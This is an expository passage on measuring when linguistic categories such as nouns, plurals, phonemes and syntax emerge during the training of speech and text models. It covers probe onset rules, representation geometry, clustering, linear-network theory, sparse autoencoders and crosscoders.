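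Some researchers use a network trained on different data as the baseline. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on spoken Dutch with a Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of other sounds. Unlike an untrained network, this baseline shows what a network gains from learning about sound in general. Its checkpoints are public, so researchers can measure it at the same training steps as the speech models.

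### Rules for dating an onset

As in the dispute over GPT-2's verb classes, an onset depends on the rule that defines it. Suppose that probes for nouns and for plurals give these scores:

| Step | Nouns | Plurals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 8,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Three reasonable rules give three different answers to which category came first:

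| Rule | Onset for nouns | Onset for plurals | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.05 above the untrained score | 1,000 | 2,000 | Nouns |
| At least half of the total gain | 2,000 | 2,000 | Neither |
| Within 0.02 of the final score | 4,000 | 2,000 | Plurals |

The noun curve starts rising before the plural curve but takes longer to level off. Whether models learn nouns before plurals therefore depends on whether "learn" means to begin learning or to finish.

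Rules that refer to the final score also depend on when training stopped. If the researcher trained the model for another 8,000 steps and the noun score reached 0.96, the onset under the last rule would move from step 4,000 to step 16,000, even though the first 8,000 steps were unchanged.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues marked the step at which each score reached 95% of its maximum. Applying this rule to raw accuracy can produce an absurd date if the starting accuracy is high. For example, a probe that scores 0.90 on the untrained network and peaks at 0.93 passes the 0.88 threshold at step 0.

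To smooth out noise, they also fitted a curve to the scores:

*f*(*x*) = *a* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *b*))) + *c*

Here *x* is the training step, *c* is the starting score, *a* is the total gain, *b* is the step at which half the gain has occurred, and *k* sets how steep the rise is. The curve reaches 95% of its gain at *b* + 2.94/*k*, so a difference in steepness can look like a difference in timing. For example, if two structures both reach the halfway point at step 20,000, but one has *k* = 0.0004 and the other *k* = 0.0002, they reach 95% at about steps 27,400 and 34,700, respectively.

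### Gaps between checkpoints and differences between runs

An onset at step 2,000 means that the score crossed the threshold between the previous checkpoint and that one. In the example, the scores for nouns and plurals both reached half their total gain between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and no analysis of these checkpoints can show which got there first. Drawing straight lines between the scores would put nouns at about step 1,250 and plurals at about 1,460, but this assumes that both rose steadily.

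The Dutch study saved a checkpoint at every step up to 100, every tenth step up to 1,000, every hundredth up to 10,000, and less often after that, but analyzed only every thousandth step up to 100,000. Its measure of how closely activations match the sound of the recording rose sharply over the first 10,000 steps, so only about ten of the analyzed checkpoints cover the steepest part of the rise.

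The scale of a graph's horizontal axis also affects how sudden a rise looks. If a score rises between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 100,000-step run, the rise takes up 9% of a linear axis but 20% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

A single run may also be unusual, but averaging several runs can hide what happens in each. For example, if the noun score jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at step 1,000 in one run, at step 2,000 in another, and so on up to step 5,000 in a fifth, the average rises by 0.08 every thousand steps. This looks like gradual learning, although the score jumped suddenly in every run. Averaging over words has the same effect if a model learns each noun suddenly but at a different time.

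Most people who study public checkpoints can't repeat the training run, and others can often afford only two runs. If the order in which two categories emerge were random, two runs would still agree half the time. More runs would make chance agreement less likely, but they wouldn't correct measurement errors. If a probe detects plurals more easily than nouns, plurals will appear to emerge too early in every run.

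### Phases in the geometry of activations

A network's activations also change as a whole during training, which can affect any probe's score. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured these changes in Pythia and OLMo 2. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 texts and recorded the last layer's activation at each text's final token.

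They then worked out how much the activations vary in each direction. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction *i*, the effective number of dimensions is

RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

RankMe is 4 when four directions each account for 25% of the variation, but 1.8 when one direction accounts for 85% and the other three for 5% each.

The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its text, fell almost steadily throughout training, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again. Li and colleagues found that the activations first collapse onto a few main directions during a short warm-up phase, while the learning rate is still rising. The effective number of dimensions then grows two- to threefold in an expansion phase they call "entropy-seeking". In the compression phase that follows, variation concentrates in the strongest directions again. They found the same sequence in models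 from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in the middle layers as well as the last. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model expanded and compressed again late in training.

These phases coincided with changes in behaviour. Towards the end of the expansion phase, Pythia's predictions were most similar to those of a simple statistical model based on how often short word sequences occur in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during compression.

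A probe for nouns could improve during the expansion phase even if nothing specific to nouns had changed. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can usually reproduce an arbitrary two-way labelling of up to about 2*d* points. Doubling the dimensions from 100 to 200 would raise the number of words a linear probe can memorise from about 200 to about 400. This is only a rough guide, because RankMe measures how evenly variation is spread, and a probe can amplify directions with little variation. But it is another reason to repeat the control task at each checkpoint. If accuracy on random labels rises as much as accuracy on nouns, the additional dimensions may explain both.

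Directions with little variation also affect the model's performance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the strongest directions instead had little effect. A researcher who looks for a noun category in a plot of the two or three strongest directions might miss it at every checkpoint.

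To explain the phases, the team analysed a much simpler network and found that all three appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. The network separated common tokens first and rare ones later, when it had to reuse directions that were already strong. If language models behave similarly, a researcher who tests common nouns will find that the category appears earlier in training than one who tests rare nouns.

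Li and colleagues did not probe for grammatical categories, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational. It therefore remains open whether nouns become a category in any particular phase.

### One probe for phonemes, nouns and syntax

Orhan and colleagues tried to make different kinds of linguistic structure comparable by using the same probe for all of them. They adapted Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which also works with distances that don't come from syntax trees:

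- For phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, the distance between two vowels is the number of articulatory features they don't share. It ranges from 0 to 12.
- For noun meanings, it is the number of links between two entries in WordNet, a database that places *dog* below *carnivore* and *carnivore* below *mammal*.
- For syntax, it is the distance in the dependency tree, as in the original study.

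The score is the correlation between these distances and the ones the probe predicts, so 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For the speech models, the team turned the written sentences and words into synthetic speech. They used only nouns from WordNet, because otherwise a probe could score well just by distinguishing nouns from verbs.

| Structure | Wav2Vec 2.0, English speech | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
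|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Noun meanings | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Syntax | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The phoneme result is the most convincing. An untrained model scored only about 0.2, and models trained on French, music or environmental sounds also mostly did poorly. A two-dimensional map arranged the English vowels by tongue position, much as phoneticians do.

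### Meaning or sound?

The score for noun meanings in speech models is low, and the control models nearly account for it:

| Parameters | English speech | French speech | Music | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.080 | – | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 94 million | 0.104 | – | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 315 million | 0.147 | 0.126 | – | – |

The smallest model did as well when trained on music as when trained on English speech. Among the medium-sized models, the one trained on music scored about two-thirds as high as the one trained on English. A network can't learn from music that dogs are carnivores, but *dog* and *hunting dog* sound alike and are also close together in WordNet. Orhan and colleagues conclude that most of the speech models' score comes from such similarities in sound. Keeping test entries out of the probe's training data doesn't prevent this, because *dog* can be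 in one set and *hunting dog* in the other.

The English model showed some evidence of meaning. In a test of whether a word's nearest neighbours belonged to the same WordNet category, it did better than a model trained on environmental sounds in 167 of 187 categories, each with more than 100 members.

Text models could benefit from the same overlap, since *dog* and *hunting dog* also share letters and usually a token. But the overlap would help small models about as much as large ones. Pythia's score rose from 0.12 with 70 million parameters to 0.29 with 1.4 billion, so the larger models must have learned something more about how nouns are related.

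The team also used WordNet categories to test a prediction, based on simpler networks, that models learn broad classes before narrow ones. The prediction did not hold, because the main groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, did not separate before smaller groups such as dogs and cats. However, this analysis seems to use a speech model, so the result may partly reflect when groups of similar-sounding words appear.

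### Why word order looks like syntax

Control models also scored fairly well on syntax, because words that are close together in a sentence tend to be close together in its tree. Across the ten pairs of words in *The dog chased a cat*, distances based only on word order have a rank correlation of 0.72 with distances in the tree. The speech model's score of 0.76 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from word order.

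Orhan and colleagues checked this by comparing the probe's distances with a plain chain in which every word is linked to the next. The distances from the control models matched the chain and the true tree about equally well, but those from the models trained on English matched the tree better. De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran a similar check on their Dutch models. The models trained on speech eventually came closer to the tree than to the chain, while the model trained on other sounds stayed closer to the chain. So speech models learn some syntax, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

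### The order of emergence in speech

To compare the timing, Orhan and colleagues fitted a curve to each score in the 94-million-parameter English speech model and rescaled all three to run from 0 to 1. The phoneme score rose first, then the score for noun meanings, then the score for syntax, and each took roughly ten times as much data as the one before.

The middle position means little because most of the noun score comes from sound, so the curve may mainly show when the probe can detect that two words sound alike. The team says the order of meaning and syntax remains unresolved, since the model learned only part of the noun structure. Rescaling hides this partial learning by stretching a score that never gets much above 0.10 to the same height as one that reaches 0.76.

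The study also shows that the estimated time of emergence depends heavily on the onset rule. It dates the emergence of phonemes to about 1 billion words, or 90,000 steps. If two tenfold gaps followed that date, syntax would emerge at around 100 billion words. But the longest English speech run with public checkpoints has 400,000 steps, or about 4.4 billion words at the same rate. The study must therefore measure the gaps at an earlier point on the curves than the one it uses for the date.

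Orhan and colleagues estimate that models need between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as children for these structures to emerge. A child hears about 10 million words in the first year, a hundredth of what the model needed for phonemes. Defining onset differently might change the model's figure by a factor of a few, but probably not by a hundred. How the data are counted matters more, since the speech model was trained on the same recordings many times and the billion words include every repetition. The evidence also differs, because researchers infer what infants know from their behaviour but test the model by probing its internal representations.

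### Nine structures in Dutch speech models

De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six speech models on the same 831 hours of Dutch so they could vary the training task while keeping the data constant. Two were Wav2Vec 2.0 models, trained to pick the correct masked sound from several alternatives. Two were HuBERT models, trained to predict which group of similar sounds a masked stretch belonged to. The last two were also HuBERT models, but the groups they predicted came from the activations of the first HuBERT pair. The two models in each pair differed only in their random seed.

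The team measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax. They avoided ordinary classification accuracy because a later study by Saphra and Lopez had found other measures more sensitive to small differences between checkpoints. For parts of speech, they fitted a projection that pulled nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs apart, and then measured how tightly each class clustered. For each word, this silhouette score is

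(*B* − *A*) / max(*A*, *B*)

where *A* is its average distance to words in its own class and *B* is its average distance to words in the nearest other class. A noun that is on average 2 units from other nouns and 3 from verbs scores 0.33. The projection was fitted on some words and tested on others, with 50 words per class, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising individual words.

In the Wav2Vec 2.0 models and the first pair of HuBERT models, acoustic similarity levelled off first, followed by a group of measures for sounds, syllables and words, and finally by parts of speech and syntax. In the Wav2Vec 2.0 model that the study describes in most detail, most linguistic scores overtook the non-speech baseline at around step 10,000, but parts of speech did so at about step 25,000 and syntax at about step 50,000.

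Saphra and Lopez found that models learn parts of speech early, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies made different comparisons. Saphra and Lopez compared parts of speech with the topic of a text, whereas de Heer Kloots and colleagues compared them with sounds and words. A text model's input is also already divided into words, while a speech model first has to find them in a continuous signal. Whether a category counts as early or late therefore depends on what else the researcher measures and what input the model receives.

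The order was similar for both seeds of each type, but it changed with the training task. In the second pair of HuBERT models, the curves rose more nearly in parallel, and measures of sounds and syllables leveled off first. The earlier HuBERT models had captured these same structures best in the layer that supplied the groups. The team concludes that the new prediction targets caused the change. All six models were trained on the same recordings, so the order in which structures emerge is not simply a property of Dutch.

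Training some of the models for another 100,000 steps hardly changed most scores, but syntax scores kept improving. If onset is defined based on the maximum score, syntax would therefore have a later onset in the longer run.

Syntax might emerge late because a model has to recognise words before it can learn how they combine, or only because syntax depends on longer stretches of speech, which the models learn to use later. De Heer Kloots and colleagues point out that curves alone can't show which explanation is right, and they propose suppressing information about word forms during training to see whether syntax still emerges.

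## Finding categories without labels

A probe can only detect the categories in its labels. Other methods group the activations first, and the researcher names the groups afterwards. The researcher's expectations can still influence the results, for example through the training text or the choice of groups to inspect.

### Clusters in a small network

Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences such as *woman smash plate*. At each step, its 150 hidden units received one word and a copy of their own previous activations, so their new activations depended on that word and what came before it. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the inputs for *cat* and *dog* were no more alike than those for *cat* and *smash*.

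After training the network for six passes through 10,000 sentences, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through again and saved the hidden activation for every occurrence of a word. He averaged the activations for each distinct word and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two most similar vectors or groups until everything forms a single tree. The tree's main division was between nouns and verbs. The nouns split into animates and inanimates, and the animates into humans and animals. The verbs split by whether they took an object.

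The network had no labels, but Elman had put most of this structure into the text. A program generated the sentences from 13 word classes, such as humans, food and verbs of destroying, and a set of templates, such as a human followed by a verb of destroying and something fragile. Elman's list included classes for kinds of noun but none for nouns as a whole. The network grouped all nouns together because the templates used them in similar ways, starting every sentence with a noun followed by a verb.

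Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging each word's activations could produce such clusters without any learning. Even with random weights, the activation at *glass* depends partly on the previous word, which is often *smash* or *break*. The same verbs come before *plate*, so the averaged vectors for the two words would be similar. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual activations and reported the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch. This avoids averaging, but the activations still depend partly on the previous word, so an untrained network would have been a more direct control.

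Elman then gave the trained network a new word, *zog*, wherever *man* could occur. Without further training, *zog* took the place of *man* in the tree, among the other words for humans. No training sentence had contained *zog*, so the words before it must have determined where its activation fell. The test resembles Berko's but is easier to pass, because the network only has to place words by their context. The result doesn't show that the network connects one property of humans with another, for example by predicting the right verbs after *zog*.

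The same method works during training. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained simple recurrent networks on strings from an artificial grammar and clustered their activations at different points in training. In 2018, Philip Huebner and Jon Willits trained recurrent networks on transcripts of speech to children and found that nouns from the same semantic category developed similar representations. Nobody had designed the word classes in that text, though the researchers still chose which categories to score.

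### Why broad distinctions can come first

Infants seem to grasp broad conceptual distinctions before fine ones, although psychologists dispute what the infants' behaviour shows. Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, found that a network trained to answer queries about the properties of objects also learned broad distinctions first. They attribute this to coherent covariation, meaning that some properties vary together across many objects. For example, things that move by themselves also tend to have limbs and faces.

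*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses this process in linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to learn this table:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
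| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits the table into independent patterns, each with a singular value *s* that measures its strength. If *a* is the strength the network has learned so far, and the weights start out small, then

τ *da*/*dt* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where τ sets the speed of learning. The factor *a* appears because each pattern passes through two layers of weights, and neither layer can learn quickly while the other is weak. A pattern therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. It reaches half its final strength at

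*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

where *a*₀ is its strength at the start. With *a*₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the times are:

| Pattern | Singular value | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.45 |

At *t* = 2.5, the network has learned 77% of the difference between animals and plants, but only 13% of the difference between canaries and salmon.

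The order depends on the table, not on what the words mean. Without the rows for *moves* and *has roots*, the singular value for animals versus plants falls to 1, and this distinction no longer comes before the others. So the theory doesn't predict that every language model will learn every broad class early. In the speech model that Orhan and colleagues tested, for example, the main groups of mammals didn't separate before the smaller ones.

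In a network without the hidden layer, each item has its own weights, so learning about canaries doesn't affect what the network learns about salmon, and every pattern reaches half its strength at *t* = 0.69. This network is a memoriser, much like the Zero-Sensitivity Learner in Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations. In those simulations, class differences seemed to come first because the two tests had different thresholds. If a researcher instead measures each difference as a share of its final size, class differences no longer come first in this example's memoriser, but they still do in the deep network. Relative size is therefore a better basis for comparison, at least in linear networks.

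### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each activation to one branch of a tree, but *students* is a noun, a plural and a word for people all at once. A sparse autoencoder can represent these properties separately, because it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *x* is the activation and *x̂* the reconstruction. The vector *f* gives how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features.

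Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, for a total of 7. It could also use only the third with strength 5. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. If plural nouns often had activations along (0.6, 0.8), that direction would be a candidate for a plural feature, even though nobody supplied the label "plural".

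Researchers can't simply train one autoencoder per checkpoint and compare the results. Feature 500 in one autoencoder has no special relation to feature 500 in another, and matching features by direction is unreliable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of features recurred when an autoencoder was retrained on the same model and data from different random weights. If two autoencoders for one checkpoint differ this much, a difference between autoencoders for two checkpoints may not reflect anything the model learned.

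### Crosscoders

A crosscoder solves the matching problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints. For each token, it takes the activations *x*ₖ from every checkpoint *k* and computes

*f* = ReLU(Σₖ *E*ₖ*x*ₖ + *b*)

*x̂*ₖ = *D*ₖ*f* + *c*ₖ

loss = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x̂*ₖ|² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢₖ|

The vector *d*ᵢₖ is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *k*, |*d*ᵢₖ| is its length and λ is the weight of the penalty. A feature has one activation strength per token but can have a different direction and length at each checkpoint. If a feature does not help reconstruct an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its length there towards zero.

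The relative decoder norm compares these lengths between two checkpoints:

relative decoder norm = |*d*ᵢ₂| / (|*d*ᵢ₁| + |*d*ᵢ₂|)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the later one. For example, a length of 0.1 in the earlier checkpoint and 1 in the later one gives 0.91.

The shared activation strength can hide which words a partly trained model groups together. Suppose the early checkpoint groups only *people* and *students*, while the later one also includes *bloggers*. The crosscoder may activate the feature on *bloggers* because of the later checkpoint alone. The feature might then have a moderate length at the early checkpoint because it fits some of its members well, but it would have a similar length if that checkpoint represented the whole class weakly. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to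 examine the early activations word by word.

### Measuring what a feature contributes

A feature can take up a large part of the activations without affecting the behaviour of interest. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured how much each feature contributed to subject-verb agreement. For a prefix such as *The students*, they started from

*m* = ln *p*(wrong verb) − ln *p*(correct verb)

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in *m* when a researcher sets the feature to zero. If this lowered the probability of *are* from 0.20 to 0.15 and raised the probability of *is* from 0.05 to 0.10, *m* would rise from −1.39 to −0.41. The effect would be 0.98, and the positive sign would mean that the feature had made *are* more likely relative to *is*.

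The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, compares the sizes of these effects across checkpoints:

RelIEᵢₖ = |IEᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |IEᵢⱼ|

RelIE shows when a feature matters most but not how much it matters. Effects of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 at three checkpoints give RelIE values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and effects ten times smaller would give the same values. RelIE also ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature with an effect of 0.5 at one checkpoint and −0.5 at another would count as shared, even though it had gone from helping to harming agreement.

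Zeroing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the team estimated the effects from gradients, which show how *m* responds to small changes in each feature. To check these estimates, they zeroed each task's ten most important features one at a time. In Pythia, the relative sizes of the measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with the relative decoder norm. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates the quantity measured in the check, but its high correlation still shows that the estimates were good.

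### From word endings to wider classes

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders, each with 16,384 features, on the middle layer of three models with about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. In Pythia, they focused on the early rise in agreement accuracy, between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and added the final checkpoint at 286 billion. For each checkpoint, they selected the ten features with the strongest effects on agreement. Annotators who didn't see the RelIE values then described each feature from the text that activated it most.

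These are some of the features from the crosscoder for three Pythia checkpoints:

| What the feature responds to | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece *-ans* | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece *-ists* | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Singular *woman* | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for humans | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
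| Nouns formed from verbs, such as *reactions* | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from specific tokens to more abstract grammatical classes. The table fits this account, but their other crosscoders complicate it. In the crosscoder trained only on the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns that name groups of people had an effect only at 1 billion. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs had an effect only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint in that comparison, whereas the similar feature in Pythia appeared late. When a class appears therefore depends on the model and on which checkpoints the crosscoder is trained on together.

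Features that appear late in training aren't always abstract. Two of the nine features specific to Pythia's final checkpoint responded to line breaks, as did three of the seven specific to OLMo's.

The clearest result comes from Pythia, whose accuracy was stable between 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Many features were important at both checkpoints, but others mattered at only one, so the model reached the same accuracy with partly different features. A behavioural test of agreement alone would not have detected this change.

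The crosscoder also reconstructs some checkpoints better than others. Replacing the original activations with reconstructions raised Pythia's prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The increase was smaller early in training partly because the model's loss was already high, so imperfect reconstructions could do less damage. But the increase at the end also means that the final model uses information the crosscoder doesn't capture, which may include further categories.

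### Features that merge across languages

The team looked for features in BLOOM that were shared by several languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, some of the most important features were specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English. At later checkpoints, they found more shared features. One responded to words for *boss*, including French *chef* and Spanish *jefe*, probably because the test sentences used that noun often.

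Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features for number agreement in each language and counted how many appeared on more than one list. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose substantially by 341 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. They suggest that the model may represent more complex agreement systems separately. In Hindi, for example, the verb can agree with its object.

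Not all individual features follow this trend. One feature specific to the 6-billion-token checkpoint already responded to plural nouns in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi. Of the six features specific to the final checkpoint in the English and French comparison, one responded to punctuation and brackets, and the annotators couldn't interpret the other five. The evidence that languages come to share more features is therefore stronger than the evidence that these features represent grammatical categories.

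### A turning point around step 1,000

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) follows features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features. The checkpoints start at step 0, which let the researchers separate features already present in the randomly initialized network from features that formed during training.

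The features from the random network dropped sharply around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times, some gradually and some abruptly. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Two more Pythia runs with different random seeds and a GPT-2 run from the Stanford series had the same turning point.

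The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, so the model must already be learning something. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens. The predictions quickly came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest value that these frequencies allow. They therefore divide training into a statistical phase, in which the model learns these frequencies, and a feature-learning phase. Correct predictions in the statistical phase are poor evidence that the model has learned a category, because a table of token-pair frequencies could produce them too.

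The division fits part of what Bayazit and colleagues found, since their Pythia checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, or about steps 500 and 2,000, fall on either side of the turning point. But the statistical phase can't consist only of word pairs. Jian and Manning found that soon after step 100, GPT-2's predictions for the word after *to the* began to differ between *give* and *go*. A model that looked only at the previous word, *the*, would make the same prediction for both verbs. Either the model learns some longer patterns before most features form, or the crosscoders miss the early features behind those patterns.

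Features also changed direction. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and they rotated more slowly after that. A fixed probe from the final checkpoint could therefore miss an early category.

### Do complex features come later?

To compare features that formed at different times, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was a modest 0.31, so timing accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ratings. The scale also doesn't measure grammatical abstraction. A feature for a single word scores 1 and a feature for words of the same class scores 2, so a feature that identifies nouns perfectly might count as simple.

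Their analysis of agreement bears more directly on categories. In sentences like *The teachers near the desk are*, the model has to connect the verb to *teachers* across a phrase that contains a singular noun. Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of the intervening phrase came later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt agreement. It seems the model could recognise plurals before it had everything it needed to use them in longer sentences.

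A single category can also be split across several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each at a different stage of training. They found more such splits in larger dictionaries, but they consider the problem rare and saw it mainly among features that are active very often. Splitting could make a continuous category appear to vanish and re-emerge. In a possible example from the OLMo dictionary, one feature for regular plural nouns matters only at 4 billion tokens, and another with nearly the same description matters only at 33 billion.

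### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers usually judge a feature by whether they can describe what activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and had a language model describe each feature. They then highlighted tokens in new examples and had the language model use the description to judge whether the highlights were in the right places.

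For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for the trained one. Among the smallest models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network produces features that people can describe, provided that each token has a consistent input vector. Probes can find parts of speech in untrained networks for the same reason.

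The random networks' features were mostly tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, as Jian and Manning did for predictions. A feature active only on *dog* has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight nouns has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents a category, because the control with changing input vectors also had high entropy. A feature for a category should be active on many different words, and a description of it should predict which ones.

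By this standard, the early *-ans* feature in Pythia is weak evidence of learning, because a random network could have a feature for the same token. The feature's effect on verb agreement is better evidence, since the model has to learn that words with this ending tend to take a plural verb. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that features from early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret, so when a category seems to be missing at an early checkpoint, the annotators may have been unable to recognise it.

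### Distortion by massive activations

Some activations contain a few extremely large values, which Delisle and Tan call massive activations. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along one direction. This can spoil the selection of important features and the usual measure of reconstruction quality.

A common type of autoencoder limits the number of active features but does not penalize their strength. It can reconstruct the dominant direction with many combinations of features, and different training runs produce different combinations. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Three of the Pythia models showed the same problem.

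The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, it accounts for 96.4% of the variation. If the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly and leaves 1% of the total variation unexplained, that 1% is 28% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Any information about nouns and plurals could be in the part the autoencoder misses.

Removing the dominant direction before training largely fixed the selection problem, as did a penalty on the strength of features. Bayazit and colleagues used such a penalty, so their rankings are probably less affected. Ge and colleagues used JumpReLU, which switches off weak features. Delisle and Tan found that only 12% to 26% of the top features in the three Pythia models recurred in autoencoders of this type. These results come from autoencoders for single checkpoints, and Ge and colleagues combined JumpReLU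 with a different penalty, so the figures may not carry over to their crosscoders. A direct test would be to train a second crosscoder from different random weights and check whether the plural features return.

### Categories that the researcher didn't supply

In the Pythia study, researchers supplied the distinction between singular and plural by selecting features for their effect on verb agreement, using pairs of verbs that differ mainly in number. Unsurprisingly, many of the selected features responded to plurals. But the researchers didn't specify that one feature should cover plural words for people, or that another should cover compound nouns in scientific writing. These categories came from the text, the model and the crosscoder, and a standard set of part-of-speech tags includes neither.

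Only one of the features described for Pythia and OLMo covers nouns in general. Annotators found it in OLMo, and it includes common nouns and names, singular and plural, single words and compounds. It had no effect on agreement after 4 billion tokens of training, and equal effects at 33 billion and 3 trillion. Features for plural nouns already affected agreement at 4 billion, so the narrower category seems to have come first, whereas in the animal and plant example the broader one did.

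This order may simply result from how the team chose the features. A plural feature helps the model choose between *is* and *are*, whereas a noun feature that responds equally to *dog* and *dogs* doesn't. OLMo could have had a general noun feature at 4 billion tokens that had no effect on the choice of verb. A researcher could test this by measuring the feature's length at each checkpoint, which doesn't depend on the agreement task, and by checking whether the feature already covered rare nouns in the early activations.

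## Testing whether the model uses the category

The results for untrained networks show that a probe can find a category the model doesn't use. This can also happen in trained networks. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, with nouns at (1, 0.5) and verbs at (−1, 0.5), and the next layer uses only the second number. A probe can separate nouns from verbs perfectly using the first number, but setting that number to zero wouldn't change the model's predictions. The distinction may be left over from the word vectors, or an earlier layer may already have used it.

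This is a problem for studies that repeat a probe at many checkpoints. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that these studies assume changes in probe scores directly reflect what the model acquires. To find out whether a model uses a category, a researcher has to change the vocabulary, the activations or the training and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

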